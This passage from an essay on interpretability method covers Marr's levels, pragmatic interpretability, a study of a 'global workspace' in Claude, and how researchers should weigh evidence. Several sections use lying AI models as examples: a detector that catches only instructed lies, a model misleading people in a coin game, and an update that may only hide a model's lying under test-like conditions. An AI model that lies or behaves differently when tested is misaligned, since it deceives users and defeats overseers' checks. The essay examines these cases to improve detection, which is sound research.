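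So the three investigations can't be completely separate. If a lie is a statement that the model represents as false, researchers can't apply that definition with full confidence until they know what the model represents. They might begin with a rough behavioural definition, look for the procedure behind the clearest cases, and then revise the definition. In 2024, He and colleagues thought that interpretability researchers had concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. Starting with a circuit is risky when studying deception, because the researcher may find the part that outputs "right".

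### Different people need different explanations

He and colleagues suggest that, because interpretability is partly engineering, the best measure of understanding may be how much it helps people repair systems or train better ones. The philosopher Carlos Zednik applies a similar idea to everyone who deals with an AI system, matching Marr's levels to the questions they ask. A rejected loan applicant mainly needs to know what the system does and why, which are questions for the computational level. A developer who has to repair the system also needs the two lower levels, to learn how it works and where to change it.

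This is sensible advice about which question to answer first, but it can't establish which answer is true. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that her income was too low. This explanation is simple, and she can act on it. But if raising her income in the application leaves the decision unchanged, while changing her postcode reverses it, the explanation is false for the purpose she cares about.

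People can also be wrong about which level they need. Hamrick and Mohamed discuss a tool that predicts whether a hospital patient will get worse. A doctor might think she only needs to know what the tool predicts and how early. But its designers may have kept only the average of each six-hour block of measurements. A patient whose temperature rises from 37 to 39 degrees in one block then looks the same to the tool as one whose temperature falls from 39 to 37. The doctor can't learn this from the tool's stated goal, so she also needs to know how it represents the data.

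In late 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, led by Neel Nanda, argued for choosing research in this practical way, which they called pragmatic interpretability. They said researchers should begin with a concrete problem in AI safety rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks. They recommended measuring progress on a task that stands in for the problem and trying simple methods before complicated ones. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal of fully understanding how networks work.

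A pragmatist in this sense needn't be a pragmatist about levels. Someone can believe that a network has a real algorithm and still think that finding it is a poor use of the next six months. The practical approach also has the clear advantage that its methods can be shown to fail. A method for detecting lies has failed if it misses most of them, however elegant the account of its features.

Success on a test task is informative only to the extent that the task represents the real problem. Imagine a detector that catches 95 out of 100 lies told by an AI model and never flags an honest answer. If every lie in the test followed an instruction to mislead, the detector may be responding only to the instruction. It would then miss lies the model told without being instructed to, which are the ones that matter most. Researchers could add any examples they had of unprompted lies to the test, but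 they can't collect examples of every lie a future model might tell. Knowing what the detector responds to would help them decide where to look for failures, and this doesn't require explaining the whole network.

### Does a language model have a workspace?

Some researchers describe what they find in a network in terms from psychology. In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, whose title refers to a theory about the brain. According to this theory, most mental processing is automatic and inaccessible, but a small amount of information enters a "global workspace", where many processes can use it. We can then talk about it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a deliberate plan for a shopping trip, which people can describe and control, with the processes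 that adjust their posture as they read.

To look for something similar in a model, the researchers invented a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which each output changes as each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the J-lens measures the effect of activations on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is "poised to verbalize".

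The averaging matters because a direction in activation space can strongly affect a word's score without consistently raising it. Suppose a small push along one direction raises the score of the word "France" by 2, 1 and 3 in three contexts, an average of 2. A push along another direction raises it by 4 in one context, lowers it by 4 in the next, and does nothing in the third, an average of zero. Only the first direction is consistently tied to saying "France". The researchers call the set of representations found this way the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe it as occupying a band of the model's middle layers.

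The researchers report that the J-space has a causal role in tasks that require reasoning, even though its patterns are smaller in magnitude than other representations. Once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to find the country's capital, currency or continent. When they ran Claude without access to its J-space, it still conversed normally but lost higher-order abilities. Speaking fluently, using correct grammar and recalling simple facts mostly didn't depend on the J-space.

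Some of these findings support the word "workspace" more than others. The J-lens selects representations by their effect on the model's output, so the finding that the model can report them is unsurprising and largely reflects the method. The findings that the same representation helps with several different tasks, and that removing it harms reasoning more than grammar, are stronger evidence because the method doesn't guarantee them.

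A stronger test of flexible use would be to replace "France" with "Japan" in the J-space and then ask a range of questions, including some that nobody used when developing the method. If many processes read from a shared workspace, the answers should change together, to Tokyo, the yen and Asia. If the J-space only holds words the model is preparing to say, the swap might make the model say "Japan" without changing its answer about the currency.

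Researchers need to check the loss of reasoning further, because reasoning may simply be easier to disrupt than grammar. A tired person may struggle with algebra and still speak fluently, which doesn't show that algebra and speech use separate parts of the brain. He and colleagues explain that neuroscientists deal with this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part of the brain harms one ability and spares another, while damage to a different part does the reverse. Here, researchers would look for a change that ruined Claude's grammar but left it able to solve problems, perhaps giving its answers by choosing a number or pressing a button. They could also remove other directions with an equally large effect on the output and see whether reasoning suffered just as much.

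In the brain theory, the workspace also has a limited capacity, so items compete to enter it. If Claude could keep hundreds of unrelated concepts active in its J-space without interference, the J-space would lack an important feature of a workspace, and "shared representations" would be a more accurate name. If adding a second problem crowded out the first at a load researchers had predicted, thinking of the J-space as a workspace would have helped them learn something new.

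There is some sign that the term "workspace" has prompted useful questions, which a mere label wouldn't have done. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory, exchanged several rounds of comments with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, before publication. They say that the report changed partly in response to their questions, and they mark the passages of their commentary that discuss later findings. But these exchanges were with people who worked on the project at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also collects responses from other invited experts. Independent experiments would be better evidence, but *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, reproduces only a small example on an open model.

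A researcher can settle whether Claude has a workspace without deciding whether it is conscious. *J-Space* concludes that the research doesn't demonstrate whether Claude has subjective experiences. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a proposal for assessing consciousness in AI, shows why the two questions can be answered separately. It splits Marr's implementational level into three: a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions of a living organism, and the organism's connection with its environment. A workspace is a way of processing information, so it would belong to the level above these three. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a living body could therefore accept everything Gurnee and colleagues found and still deny that Claude is conscious.

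### When to stop and what to trust

Realists and pragmatists would often run the same experiments, but they have different reasons for stopping. Ku and colleagues describe a case where this matters. When R. Thomas McCoy and others asked GPT-4 to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when the answer was 29. Someone who needs to count letters can stop there and use an ordinary computer program, because a deeper explanation of GPT-4's mistakes wouldn't change her decision.

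A realist has a reason to keep looking for an explanation. "It counts, with some noise" is a poor description of the model, because one letter fewer shouldn't make a noisy counter so much worse. McCoy and colleagues had predicted such errors from the model's training. It had learned to predict text, in which 30 is more common than 29, so they expected it to favour common answers even when frequency was irrelevant. The same idea predicts errors in decoding a simple cipher, where GPT-4 was right 51% of the time if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely sequence of words.

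This explanation is at the computational level and doesn't mention circuits. A realist doesn't always have to move down to smaller parts, and there may be no canonical set of parts at the lowest level. She should look for another description when the current one's errors follow a pattern, and the better description may be more abstract. She can stop when the remaining errors look random for the inputs she wants to explain, or when the descriptions she hasn't ruled out all make the same predictions.

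Even a pragmatist has to consider how much harm a mistake could do before she settles for an explanation that seems helpful. A description that predicts 90% of a model's choices may be enough if the model recommends films. But if it controls access to a hospital's medicines, the other 10% could matter more than the rest, and she may need to study the network in as much detail as any realist would.

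Pragmatists and realists differ more over new kinds of input. If an explanation has worked on 1,000 customer questions, a pragmatist has good reason to use it on the next 1,000 questions of the same kind, but much less reason to use it when the model starts to write contracts. A realist may be willing to go further, but only if she knows what the explanation depends on and can check that it still holds. If she has found the state that makes a model mislead people in the coin game, she can look for that state while the model negotiates a contract and test whether changing it has the effect she expects.

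The test must also be one that the explanation could fail. Vilas and colleagues recommend asking how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. Suppose a method finds a "mislead" state in 90% of the models that have one, but also in 80% of those that don't. If a researcher initially thinks a model is equally likely to have the state or lack it, a positive result should raise her confidence that it has the state only from 50% to about 53%. If the method gives a false positive in only 10% of models without the state, the same result should raise her confidence to 90%. She can estimate the false positive rate by trying the method on untrained networks or on networks built without the mechanism. It also helps to restrict the alignment map in advance, because with an unrestricted map she could find the state almost anywhere.

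Further training can make either kind of explanation out of date. If a company's model stops misleading customers after an update, the update might have removed the state that produced the lies, or only made the model less likely to enter it when the instructions resemble the ones in the tests. The model's test answers would look the same in both cases, so the company couldn't tell from them whether it still needs its old account of how the model lied. To find out, researchers could restore the old state by intervention and see whether the model starts to lie again, then search for ordinary inputs that have the same effect.
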